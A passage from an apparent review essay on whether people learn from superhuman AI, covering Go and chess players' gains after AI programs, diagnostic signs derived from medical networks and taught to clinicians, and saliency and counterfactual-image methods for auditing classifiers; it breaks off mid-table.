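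A handicap match is a better check on strength, because only the result counts, not how closely a player imitates the program. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in a three-game series in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper report, quotes him as saying that KataGo's third move was so unexpected that all his preparation was useless. This fits the view that much of modern opening skill is memory. But he won the next two games, the last by 11.5 points, as the Korean journalist 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

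The conditions helped him, because he had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. There is no similar match from 2015 to compare it with, so the result shows how strong he is now but not how much of his strength came from studying programs.

### Korean players who were away in the army

A rise in scores after 2016 might have causes other than AI, such as better coaching. To isolate the effect of the programs, researchers look for players who had less access to them.

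Shin, Kim and Kim compared Go professionals doing the 18 to 24 months of military service required of South Korean men with other Korean professionals, using data from 2014 to 2020. Players in the army could enter at most one tournament a month and had neither the time nor the computers to study with AI. The other professionals improved after Leela Zero, a free superhuman program, came out in October 2017, while those in the army showed no clear change.

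The army also kept players from practising in general, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of AI. The army group was probably much smaller too, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

AlphaGo's games were public from March 2016, but professional Go players barely improved until they could run a program themselves. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning rather than its moves alone. By "reasoning" they mean the candidate moves, win probabilities and expected continuations that Leela Zero displays, though these outputs don't explain why the network prefers a move.

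The writer Karlsson doubts their explanation. It seems to him that players on Go forums use the software mainly to find where their win rate suddenly fell, so they can study their worst mistakes. He suggests that open programs helped because players could absorb an enormous number of AI moves without reasoning about them. Both explanations fit the data. Players had only a limited set of AlphaGo games to study, but they could use Leela Zero to analyze any position and evaluate every alternative they had considered, so they gained more examples and more information about each one at the same time.

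### Young players and old players

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared age groups instead. They scored 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019 with Leela Zero, concentrating on the first 30 moves. They dated the arrival of AI to February 2017, when an update to an earlier program, Leela, made superhuman play available to the public. Nobody had recorded who used these programs, but players under 27, the median age, seemed likely to have used them more. The extra effect on the young is

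(young after − young before) − (old after − old before)

This removes anything that affected both groups equally. It also removes part of AI's effect, because older players used the programs too. Choi and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds.

| Measure | Change after February 2017 |
|---|---|
| Average loss of win rate per move, all players | Down 0.756 percentage points, from 2.47 |
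| Moves that lost ten points or more | Down 33.7 per cent |
| Size of the worst mistake in a game | Down 21.9 per cent |
| Extra improvement per move among younger players | 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points |
| Younger players' win rate against older ones | Up from 53.1 to 58.5 per cent |

Players of all levels improved, the weakest somewhat more than the strongest. Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, whose country had shown much less interest in AlphaGo.

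The win rate is valuable evidence because it does not depend on a program's evaluations. But after Choi and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the younger players' advantage in win rate had grown by only 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of that. Age may explain some of the rest, since many of the younger players were approaching their peak between 2015 and 2019 and many of the older ones were declining. Age is a less likely explanation for the change in move quality, because the two groups' move quality had followed similar paths before 2017.

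Choi and colleagues also checked how often players chose the program's top-ranked move. The share rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones. The researchers see this as confirmation that the improvement came from AI, and it probably did. But the share of moves among the program's top five rose by only 1.8 points more, so the younger players' share of second to fifth choices fell by 1.3 points relative to that of older players. About four in ten of their extra first choices therefore replaced moves that the program ranked second to fifth. It seems unlikely that they had grasped a principle that made the first choice better each time, and copying is a simpler explanation.

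The younger players' extra gain was also concentrated in the opening. It averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. If both figures are simple per-move averages, the extra gain over moves 31 to 180 was about 0.02 points per move, a tenth of that in the opening. Choi and colleagues think openings improved most because the number of possibilities is largest there and players had relied on convention. Memorisation could also explain the difference, since openings are the easiest part of the game to memorise. The records don't show which explanation is right.

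### Practice partners or teachers

Players can improve by playing a program that knows nothing they don't, because it is always available for a game. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied this with early chess computers, which went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until the late 1980s. The researchers analysed 1.6 million tournament games by more than 50,000 players between 1970 and 2000. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, the published version used a smaller sample of half a million games and 20,000 players.

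Western players improved relative to Soviet players after 1977, and Soviet players partly caught up after 1989. The fall of the Iron Curtain changed much else in Soviet life, so the dates alone don't show that chess computers caused these shifts. But early computers were more useful for practicing with White than with Black, and players' results improved more with White, which a general change in Soviet chess would not obviously explain.

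Only players weaker than the available computers benefited, and those with few chess events nearby benefited most. The computers apparently replaced human practice partners. They were imperfect replacements because they rarely made the careless mistakes people make, and players with access to them became worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders.

These findings weaken one of Choi and colleagues' arguments that professionals gained from superior knowledge rather than extra practice. They found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program far weaker than any top professional, and concluded that practice could not explain the later gains. But Gaessler and Piezunka found that a program weaker than the player is of little use for practice. Crazy Stone would have made no difference under either explanation, so professionals may have improved partly because Leela Zero was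 the first program worth practising against.

Chess has had no sudden change like the one in Go. Vaci reports in *AI & Chess decisions* that the best players have improved steadily over four decades, in step with the best programs. This parallel is only weak evidence that programs caused the improvement, since other study aids improved as well. Bilalic, Graf and Vaci (2026), in *Computers and chess masters*, examine 11.6 million decisions by elite players across two waves of computing. The first wave, in the late 1990s, brought powerful home computers and the internet at about the same time, so a player who improved might have been learning from a program or from stronger opponents online.

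Ratings do not help much in measuring overall improvement, because they compare players only with each other and stay the same if everyone improves equally. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) instead look at how often chess games end in a draw or a win for either side. After the Covid pandemic, these results resembled those of higher-rated players before it, and the shift was largest at lower ratings. They interpret this as consistent with players at every level adopting new technology. The method needs no chess program to score the moves, but results alone cannot show what the players learned.

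### How professionals study now

Shin Jin-seo has trained with programs since 2017. In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, he says that players used to replay their games together and argue about which move was the mistake, and that this has become "almost meaningless". A program now shows them where the win rate fell. Other players call him "Shin-telligence", a pun on the Korean for artificial intelligence. 羊城晚报 reports that he spends more than ten hours a day with AI and that 37.5 per cent of his moves match its suggestions, against an average of 28.5 per cent. Many of the remaining 62.5 per cent may be nearly as good by the program's evaluation.

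Professionals now train by reproducing AI moves as closely as they can, and their openings have become more alike, according to AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, which summarises a February 2026 feature in *MIT Technology Review*. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a study of professional games, also associates AI with advances in knowledge and a loss of diversity. Shin and colleagues found a rise in novelty, but their measure counts a new arrangement of the same few patterns as novel. Openings can therefore be unprecedented as whole positions and still look much the same to a professional.

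At a conference in Seoul in September 2026, Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, called the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo one of "heaven and earth" and attributed it to AI, according to the Korean journalist 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다[AI월드 2026]*. He said that a player who understands only about three in ten of a program's moves can be among the best in the world. He also thinks that, after years of study, professionals understand AI well enough to have begun playing a distinctively human game again.

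Lee's figure is only his impression, but it is striking from someone with his record. If he is roughly right, top players still do not understand most of what the programs show them. But he clearly believes that they understand some of it, and that this part determines who wins.

A program's strength can also make it a poor study aid. A reader of *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* complains in a comment that programs can't discuss a game and that players rely on them instead of thinking for themselves. tuesdaybornwhale also feels tempted to stop thinking when using a program, but knows players who have clearly improved with AI.

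### Copying, understanding and the standard for interpretability

Tournament records can't show whether a player who makes KataGo's move knows why it is good. To find out, a researcher would need positions where the usual move is wrong for a particular reason. Some joseki fail if a distant stone breaks a ladder. A player who had memorised the joseki without understanding it might still play it with that stone on the board. Such positions do occur in tournaments, but an average over millions of moves hides them.

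A professional Go player can study with KataGo instead of taking a lesson based on interpretability. KataGo is free, can analyze any position, and has probably already helped professionals improve without anyone extracting a concept from its network. Concept-based lessons are therefore worthwhile only if they help players improve more than spending the same time with the program's ordinary output would. Schut and colleagues did not make this comparison when they used puzzles to teach chess grandmasters.

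The middle of a Go game looks like the best place to try teaching experts knowledge extracted from superhuman programs. By early 2020, Korean professionals had had free access to such programs for more than two years, but their play after about move 100 had not visibly improved. Similar positions rarely recur at that stage, so memorised answers are of little use and a general idea would help much more.

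## Diagnostic signs found in medical models and taught to people

Medical researchers have also tried to teach people what a network has learned. They usually start from a single visible sign, which is easier to pass on than a plan in chess or Go. For a sign to travel from a network to a person and do some good, four things have to be true:

1. The network uses the sign, and not something else that tends to occur with it.
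2. People can name the sign, or at least describe it well enough to teach it.
3. People can see it in new cases without the network's help.
4. Looking for it improves diagnosis, or explains something that doctors could not explain before.

The signs a network uses are not always the ones that help doctors diagnose. A network may use a shortcut such as a ruler beside a mole, which anyone can see and name but which has no diagnostic value. Researchers can also misread a heat map and still guess at a sign that turns out to be useful, in which case doctors learn it more from the researchers than from the network.

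### Sun damage around actinic keratoses

Actinic keratoses are rough, sun-damaged patches of skin that can develop into skin cancer. People often misdiagnose the pigmented ones, which was one reason neural networks had beaten experts in an earlier comparison. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and their co-authors tried to find out what people were missing.

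They trained a network to sort dermoscopic images into seven diagnoses and made heat maps with a method called Grad-CAM. The last image-processing layer of such a network produces a stack of coarse maps, A₁, A₂ and so on, each showing where one learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM combines them as

H = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

where each weight w measures how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if the values in that map rose slightly. H is high in places that support the diagnosis.

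Using outlines of each lesion, the researchers divided the average heat in the surrounding skin by the average heat in the lesion. The ratio was 0.48 when the network diagnosed an actinic keratosis and 0.32 for other diagnoses. The network therefore relied more on the lesion per pixel in both cases, but gave the background relatively more weight when it diagnosed an actinic keratosis.

The heat map could not show what in the background mattered. The researchers took it to be chronic sun damage, because the sunlight that causes keratoses also damages the skin around them. They think people focus on the spot itself and ignore whatever seems irrelevant. In the blog post *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler say this idea came from a paper a reviewer had recommended, and partly from a favourite book, Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The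 sun-damage explanation is plausible, but they report no test of it on the network, such as retouching the skin to see if the diagnosis changed. The network might have responded to another property of sun-exposed skin, or to a faint edge of the keratosis outside the outline.

They tested the sign on 189 fourth-year medical students in Vienna who had no experience of detecting skin cancer. The students heard a 30-minute lecture on dermoscopy and diagnosed 25 images, six of which showed actinic keratoses. The lecturer then told them to look for sun-damaged skin around keratoses, and they diagnosed the same 25 images again. The share of correct answers rose from 32.5 to 47.3 per cent on the keratoses and from 55.2 to 59.1 per cent overall.

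Nearly all of the overall gain came from the keratoses, since a rise of 14.8 points on six of the 25 images adds about 3.6 points to the total. The students did about as well as before on the other 19 images combined. This is mildly reassuring, because students who simply answered "keratosis" more often would probably have done worse on those images, unless their extra guesses replaced answers that were already wrong. Keratoses were far more common in this test than in the collection it came from, where they and a related early cancer made up 43 of 1,412 images. At that rate, the same improvement would raise overall accuracy by less than half a point.

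The experiment had no comparison group that took the test twice without the clue, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the test or from the lecturer's reminder about keratoses. The students also weren't tested on new images. The study therefore shows that beginners could apply the sign within minutes, but not that they would remember it or that dermatologists would benefit. In another experiment in the same paper, doctors and other raters improved by 31.5 points on this class of lesion when they could see the network's probabilities for each diagnosis, the most helpful display tested. The people and images were different, but the students seem to have gained perhaps half as much from one sentence of advice, without the network.

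Dermatologists already knew that keratoses grow on damaged skin. *Where Artificial Intelligence Can Take Us* explains that they use the term "cancerization field" for an area of sun-damaged skin that contains both visible and hidden damage. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Dermatologic Screening* likewise treats a keratosis as an indicator of wider damage. The sign was therefore known but neglected. The network gave the researchers a reason to reverse the familiar inference and use the damaged skin to identify the spot. This resembles the chess example in which grandmasters know both plans but misjudge when to use the second.

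### Tumour cells beside fat

A sign found in colorectal cancer is more likely to be new. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on microscope slides and survival records from 3,652 cases of stage II or III cancer, which has not spread to distant organs. Doctors want to know which of these patients are at high risk, because chemotherapy after surgery helps only some stage II patients and can do serious harm. The researchers did not give the network a list of features to look for.

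They measured its accuracy with the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that the network gives a higher risk score to a patient who died of the cancer within five years than to one who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.70 and 0.69 on two sets of new cases. These scores are modest, and the study did not compare the network with pathologists, so it does not establish that the network was superhuman. But adding its score to nine standard items, such as age, tumour grade and spread to lymph nodes, raised the AUC from about 0.68 to 0.73 in one set and 0.72 in the other, so its score evidently contained some information that routine reports lacked.

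To find out what that was, Wulczyn and colleagues:

1. cut the tumour regions of the slides into small patches, and used a separate image-similarity network to turn each patch into a list of numbers
2. grouped patches with similar numbers into 200 clusters
3. measured how much of each patient's tumour fell into each cluster
4. fitted a formula that predicted the first network's risk score from these amounts
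5. asked three pathologists to describe sample patches from the ten clusters that together predicted the score best.

The standard items had explained only 18 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The 200 clusters explained 73 per cent in one set of cases and 80 per cent in the other, and ten of them explained about 60 per cent. Most of what the network responded to therefore corresponded to types of tissue that a person can see. However, the pathologists described one of the ten clusters as out-of-focus regions, mostly of less aggressive tumour. The network tended to associate this cluster with low risk, so anyone who adopted all ten as diagnostic signs would be treating an imaging flaw as a sign of low risk.

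The cluster with the strongest link to high risk showed small clumps of poorly organised tumour cells next to fat, which the researchers named the tumour-adipose feature. When the network scored individual patches, those with the feature averaged 2.76, those in the next-highest cluster averaged 0.97, and those showing tumour cells inside small vessels, a danger sign that pathologists already use, averaged 1.03. These scores are better evidence that the network uses the feature than the heat maps of keratoses provide for theirs, because they are the network's own responses to the tissue.

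The amount of this one feature, measured by computer, predicted survival with an AUC of 0.66 in the first set of cases and 0.68 in the second, not far below the whole network. This is evidence against the view that a network's skill has no short explanation, at least for a network of this modest ability. The feature also predicted survival among tumours in the same depth category. This matters because tumour cells reach fat when they grow through the bowel wall, so the feature might otherwise have been just another measure of tumour depth, which pathologists already record.

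People learned to recognise it easily. In a test on 200 patches, two pathologists were right 87.0 and 90.5 per cent of the time, and three people outside that specialty scored between 90.0 and 95.5 per cent. Expertise seems to have given no advantage, contrary to what the zone of proximal development would suggest, but five people are too few to settle that.

#### Scoring whole cases by eye

Judging a patient is harder than recognising a patch, because the tumour may fill many slides. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested the harder task in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), using 258 consecutive cases from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years' experience of digestive diseases, studied example patches from the original project and images at several magnifications, discussed what counted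 as the feature, and practised on other cases from the hospital. Each then examined all the glass slides alone with an ordinary microscope, without knowing how the patients had fared, and rated the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

They gave the same rating in 72 per cent of cases. On whether the feature was widespread or not, they agreed in 90 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so researchers usually report kappa:

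κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each labelled a random fifth of the cases "widespread", they would agree on 68 per cent of all cases by chance. Agreement of 90 per cent would then give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69, the value the study reports. Published kappas for identifying tumour cells inside small vessels on the same standard stain range from 0.23 to 0.28. After a short training, the two pathologists therefore agreed more on the model-derived sign than pathologists in those studies did on an established one, though the two had trained together and other pairs might agree less.

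After settling their disagreements, they compared the ratings with the survival records. A hazard ratio of 2 means patients with the feature died at twice the rate of patients without it, after adjusting for cancer stage. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Tumour-adipose feature | Cases | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
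| Absent | 138 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

L'Imperio and colleagues say the effect depends on quantity, but the pattern in the table looks more like a threshold, with no sign of extra risk until the feature is widespread. Only 36 patients had died of the cancer, so the last column is very uncertain. Widespread presence remained a predictor after the researchers adjusted for age, tumour grade and other routine findings.

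This is the most complete transfer of a sign from a network to people so far. The network responds strongly to the sign, and pathologists can describe it. Two of them found it without a computer's help in new patients from another country, and it provided information that their usual findings did not. No one has yet shown that using the sign changes anything for patients. The study did not compare pathologists' survival predictions with and without it, or test whether treating patients differently because of it would help.

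In the same year, a group of pathologists reported a very similar sign that they had noticed by eye, without using AI, and named it SARIFA. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* defines it in colorectal cancer as at least five tumour cells touching fat cells, with no supporting tissue or inflammation between them. The two teams later worked together on *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024). A review of the evidence, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, reports substantial overlap between the two features.

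Pathologists found the sign independently, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the Graz slides on which the network was trained. Their discovery also shows that people could find the sign without the network. The pathologists' version is arguably better for teaching, because a rule about five touching cells is easier to apply consistently than a resemblance to a cluster of patches.

### Reading sex from the retina

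Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They normally can't tell from the picture whether the patient is a man or a woman, and have no reason to try. This is convenient for research because the patient's sex is always on record and the experts start with no skill at identifying it.

In 2018 a neural network predicted sex from retinal fundus photographs with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close, with an AUC of 0.93, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Their model was right 86.5 per cent of the time on photographs from its own source and 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere, according to *Comparing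 code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, so some of what it had learned was specific to the source.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), tried to isolate the features such a network uses. Their network was weaker, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets, because they had only 4,746 photographs for developing it. Heat maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also used the network to alter photographs to look more male or more female, and the male versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc.

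The researchers used these pictures only as inspiration. They wrote down 14 measurable differences, such as "the area around the disc is darker in men", and checked each on 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on another 400 photographs, after a correction for testing several ideas at once. Men's retinas had greater total vessel length, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple, and a darker ring around the disc. Length, branches and branching points all rise together, so the five findings roughly reduce to men having more visible vessels and a darker ring.

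Testing in stages helps guard against wishful reading of heat maps. Four of the nine differences that looked real in the first 100 photographs, including a larger optic disc in men, disappeared in the next 400. But measuring eyes doesn't establish that the network relies on the same differences.

Some of this was already known. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an earlier formula for judging sex that combined vessel angles, the shape of the disc and the colour around it, and reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Clinicians chose those measurements without examining a network. According to Delavari and colleagues, however, they did so because networks had succeeded at the task, which had shown that sex could be judged from fundus photographs.

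Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the signs to 26 ophthalmologists. In each test, the ophthalmologists saw 100 pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and had to pick the man's. Before training, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did equally well. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short illustrated presentation of the signs and 50 practice pairs, with the right answer shown after each.

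The ophthalmologists' scores then rose by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. If the researchers used the standard deviation of the scores before training, which was 6.5 points, the gain was about 17 points, to just under 70 per cent. An AUC is the share of such pairs that a model would order correctly, so the doctors would have done about as well as the network that inspired the lesson, though on different photographs. They would have done much worse than the networks that score above 0.9.

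The study had no group that practised on the same 50 pairs without hearing about the signs, which is the comparison in Michie's test of usable knowledge. People can learn a lot from labelled examples alone, so the ophthalmologists might have worked out the difference themselves once they saw the answers. Even so, experts can apparently learn to tell sex from a retinal scan with a quarter of an hour's training, though reviews such as *Evolution of Oculomics* still describe this as something human experts cannot do.

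### Knee pain that standard grades miss

A network can also find a signal that explains something important even when nobody can say what the signal is, as happened with knee pain. Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis on X-rays with the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago using white British patients. The grades don't match patients' pain well. In a large American data set, Black patients reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients on a 100-point scale, and 9.7 points worse than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress.

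In 2021 researchers tested this by training a network on 25,049 X-rays to predict how much pain each patient reported. Training on patients' reports allowed the network to find things that radiologists had overlooked, whereas training on radiologists' grades could at best have taught it what they already see. On X-rays from 1,295 new patients, the gap fell to 6.1 points when people with the same network score were compared. The network's measure of severity thus accounted for 43 per cent of the difference, compared with 9 per cent for the standard grade.

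The network predicted pain better than the standard grade even within racial groups, so its advantage did not come only from recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain on that basis. Versions trained without any Black patients closed much less of the gap than versions trained on the same number of X-rays from a racially mixed group.

The heat maps highlighted regions of the knee, but nobody could derive a diagnostic sign from them. The standard grade and the other features that radiologists commonly record accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Nobody has identified what accounts for the remaining 27 per cent, so radiologists can't be taught to look for it.

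The finding could still matter to patients. If surgeons judged severity by the network's score, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a replacement would rise from 11 to 22 per cent, although the researchers could not test whether those operations would relieve the pain. The network is also evidence that much of the unexplained pain has a cause inside the knee, so people have learned where to look, as they did with the retina. But even the network explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 per cent for the standard grade, so much is left to find.

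### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In a 2026 project, researchers identified the signal immediately but have much less evidence that it is real. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it, and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire, an interpretability company, then examined the model and described the work in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

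Linear probes showed that Pleiades represented both the chemical marks on each DNA fragment and the fragment's length. A sparse autoencoder helped show which of these the model used to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. Nine of the autoencoder's features accounted for most of the model's diagnostic success, and all nine were strongly correlated with length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in the marks. Fragment length reflects how DNA winds around protein spools. A fragment of about 167 base pairs contains the DNA wound around one spool plus a short connecting piece. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths, but Goodfire found no systematic work on them in Alzheimer's disease.

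The researchers next tried to do without the large model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. When they repeatedly resampled their data from 81 people, 11 candidates kept proving useful. A simple formula using only those 11 had an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. This is close to Rudin's recommendation to use a readable model in place of a black box, although here the researchers learned from the black box which measurements to try.

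With only 25 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95, which is excellent. A formula based on the chemical marks scored 0.55, but its interval (0.29 to 0.79) overlaps heavily with the first, so the claim that length carries over better to new patients is still tentative. The formula combining length, marks and cell types scored 0.84. It did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that it doesn't just detect brain disease in general.

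It is premature to call the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large general model like Pleiades), as Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page does. The evidence that Pleiades relies on fragment length is fairly good. Length is also easy to understand, and doctors don't need to learn to see it because a laboratory can measure it. But it is doubtful whether length reflects the disease. Goodfire concedes that it may instead track some confounding difference between the people in the data. The 25 test subjects came from a study with its own methods of collecting blood, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of one laboratory's methods. But if both studies handled patients' samples differently from healthy volunteers' samples, the formula could be detecting that difference rather than the disease. Goodfire says that tests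 on larger groups are under way.

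## Generated images that show what a diagnostic model responds to

The heat maps in the keratosis study highlighted the skin around each lesion, but the researchers had to guess what about that skin mattered. Heat maps of an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity as a line, have the same problem. Each beat on an ECG ends in a bump called the T-wave. *Signal or noise?* points out that if a heat map highlights the T-wave, the model could be responding to its height, shape or timing.

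The same study compared heat maps from ECG models that differed only in their random starting point. All the models were accurate, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of this disagreement may reflect the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models rely on different parts of a tracing.

### Heat maps of scrambled networks

Some heat maps barely depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replace a trained network's weights (its adjustable parameters) with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and draw the map again. Random weights contain nothing learned from training, so if the new map looks much like the original, the original can't show much about what the network learned.

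*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives two examples of failure. One common method still drew the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Another still showed a handwritten 3. That second method takes the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, and multiplies it by the pixel's brightness. A network with two pixels shows what goes wrong:

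f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradients are w₁ and w₂, so a map of gradients changes completely when the weights do. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel's value gives the map (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If the second pixel is black, x₂ is zero and this map is blank there, whatever w₂ is. For a white digit on a black background, the multiplied map can therefore highlight only the digit, even if the network is random.

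*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that several other methods do respond to the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the test depends on the task. On pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, two methods highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. So a failure on simple pictures doesn't prove that a method is useless.

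### How to make a counterfactual image

A counterfactual image shows how a picture could differ so that the model would change its diagnosis. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used this procedure for photographs of skin:

1. Take a trained classifier and leave it unchanged.
2. Train a second network, the generator, to take a photograph and a target score and return an altered photograph.
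3. Penalise the generator if the result looks fake, if the classifier's score misses the target, or if the generator can't restore the original photograph afterwards.
4. For each photograph, make one version that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
5. Show both versions to experts, without telling them which is which, and ask what differs.

The total penalty in step 3 is

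R + T + 3C

where R measures how easily a third network can tell the generator's images from real ones, T is the miss from the target score, and C is the difference between the original and the restored photograph. C is what holds the rest of the picture fixed, because every needless change is one more thing to undo. The original version of the method gave C a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it until people could see the changes.

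In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives a mole a score of 0.35 and labels anything above 0.5 malignant. A researcher asks the generator for versions that score 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. The mole gets a little darker each time, and the diagnosis changes from benign to malignant at 0.55. A few brown spots also appear on the surrounding skin, so these images don't show whether the classifier is responding to the darker mole, the spots or both. To separate the two, the researcher needs one version with only the darker mole and another with only the spots. If the first scores 0.52 and the second 0.38, darkening is enough to change the diagnosis and the spots contribute little.

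### What two dermatologists saw

DeGrave and colleagues examined five classifiers designed to distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. For each classifier, the researchers made one pair of images from each of 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs, for a total of 960 pairs. Two dermatologists independently chose the image in each pair that looked more like melanoma and noted every difference they could describe. They did not know which classifier the pair was made for or which image it classified as malignant.

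| Difference between the images | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, with one exception | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in melanoma guidelines |
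| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images | May indicate where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in ordinary photographs | May reflect skin tone, shadow or camera settings |

The dermatologists noted that one lesion was darker in most pairs, more often than they noted any other difference. Unlike the other classifiers, ModelDerm, one of the academic ones, treated darker lesions as more benign in dermoscopic images, a type of image it had never trained on. Some classifiers also responded to a blue-white veil, a hazy patch that doctors already associate with melanoma.

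The pink cue is the clearest shortcut. For the competition-style classifier, the dermatologists saw a difference in pinkness in up to 42 per cent of dermoscopic pairs. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the cue without a generator by shifting the colours of 20,260 real images. Making the images pinker lowered the malignancy scores from DeepDerm, an academic classifier, and raised those from Scanoma, an app, which matched the results from the generated pairs. The largest average change was 0.17, enough for a camera's colour settings to reverse a borderline diagnosis.

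The effect of darker surrounding skin is more worrying because it could make a classifier raise more false alarms for people with dark skin. It was strongest in the competition-style classifier, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generated images cannot show whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to lighting, but either response could cause this harm because cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly.

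The audit, published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), found no new sign worth teaching to dermatologists. The classifiers were not good candidates for revealing one, because none did well on 282 biopsy-confirmed photographs outside their training data. The procedure also finds only differences that the dermatologists could notice and describe, so it could miss the unfamiliar patterns that would count as machine-unique knowledge.

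### Changing one attribute at a time

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator called StylEx that can change attributes of an image separately. StylEx builds each image from a long list of numbers, and changing one number often changes one visible property, such as the width of a vein. Training pushes the generator to reproduce both the original image and the classifier's response to it, so the list has to include the information that determines the classifier's response.

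The researchers then raised and lowered each number by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation and recorded the classifier's score. They ranked the numbers by how often this changed the score by more than 0.15, and discarded any that moved it in opposite directions on different images. For the remaining numbers, they made animations of an image changing and showed them to a panel including engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist, either an ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist.

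Lang and colleagues applied this to eight prediction tasks. The table gives some of the attributes they found.

| Prediction | Change that raised the score | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract, from a photograph of the eye | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
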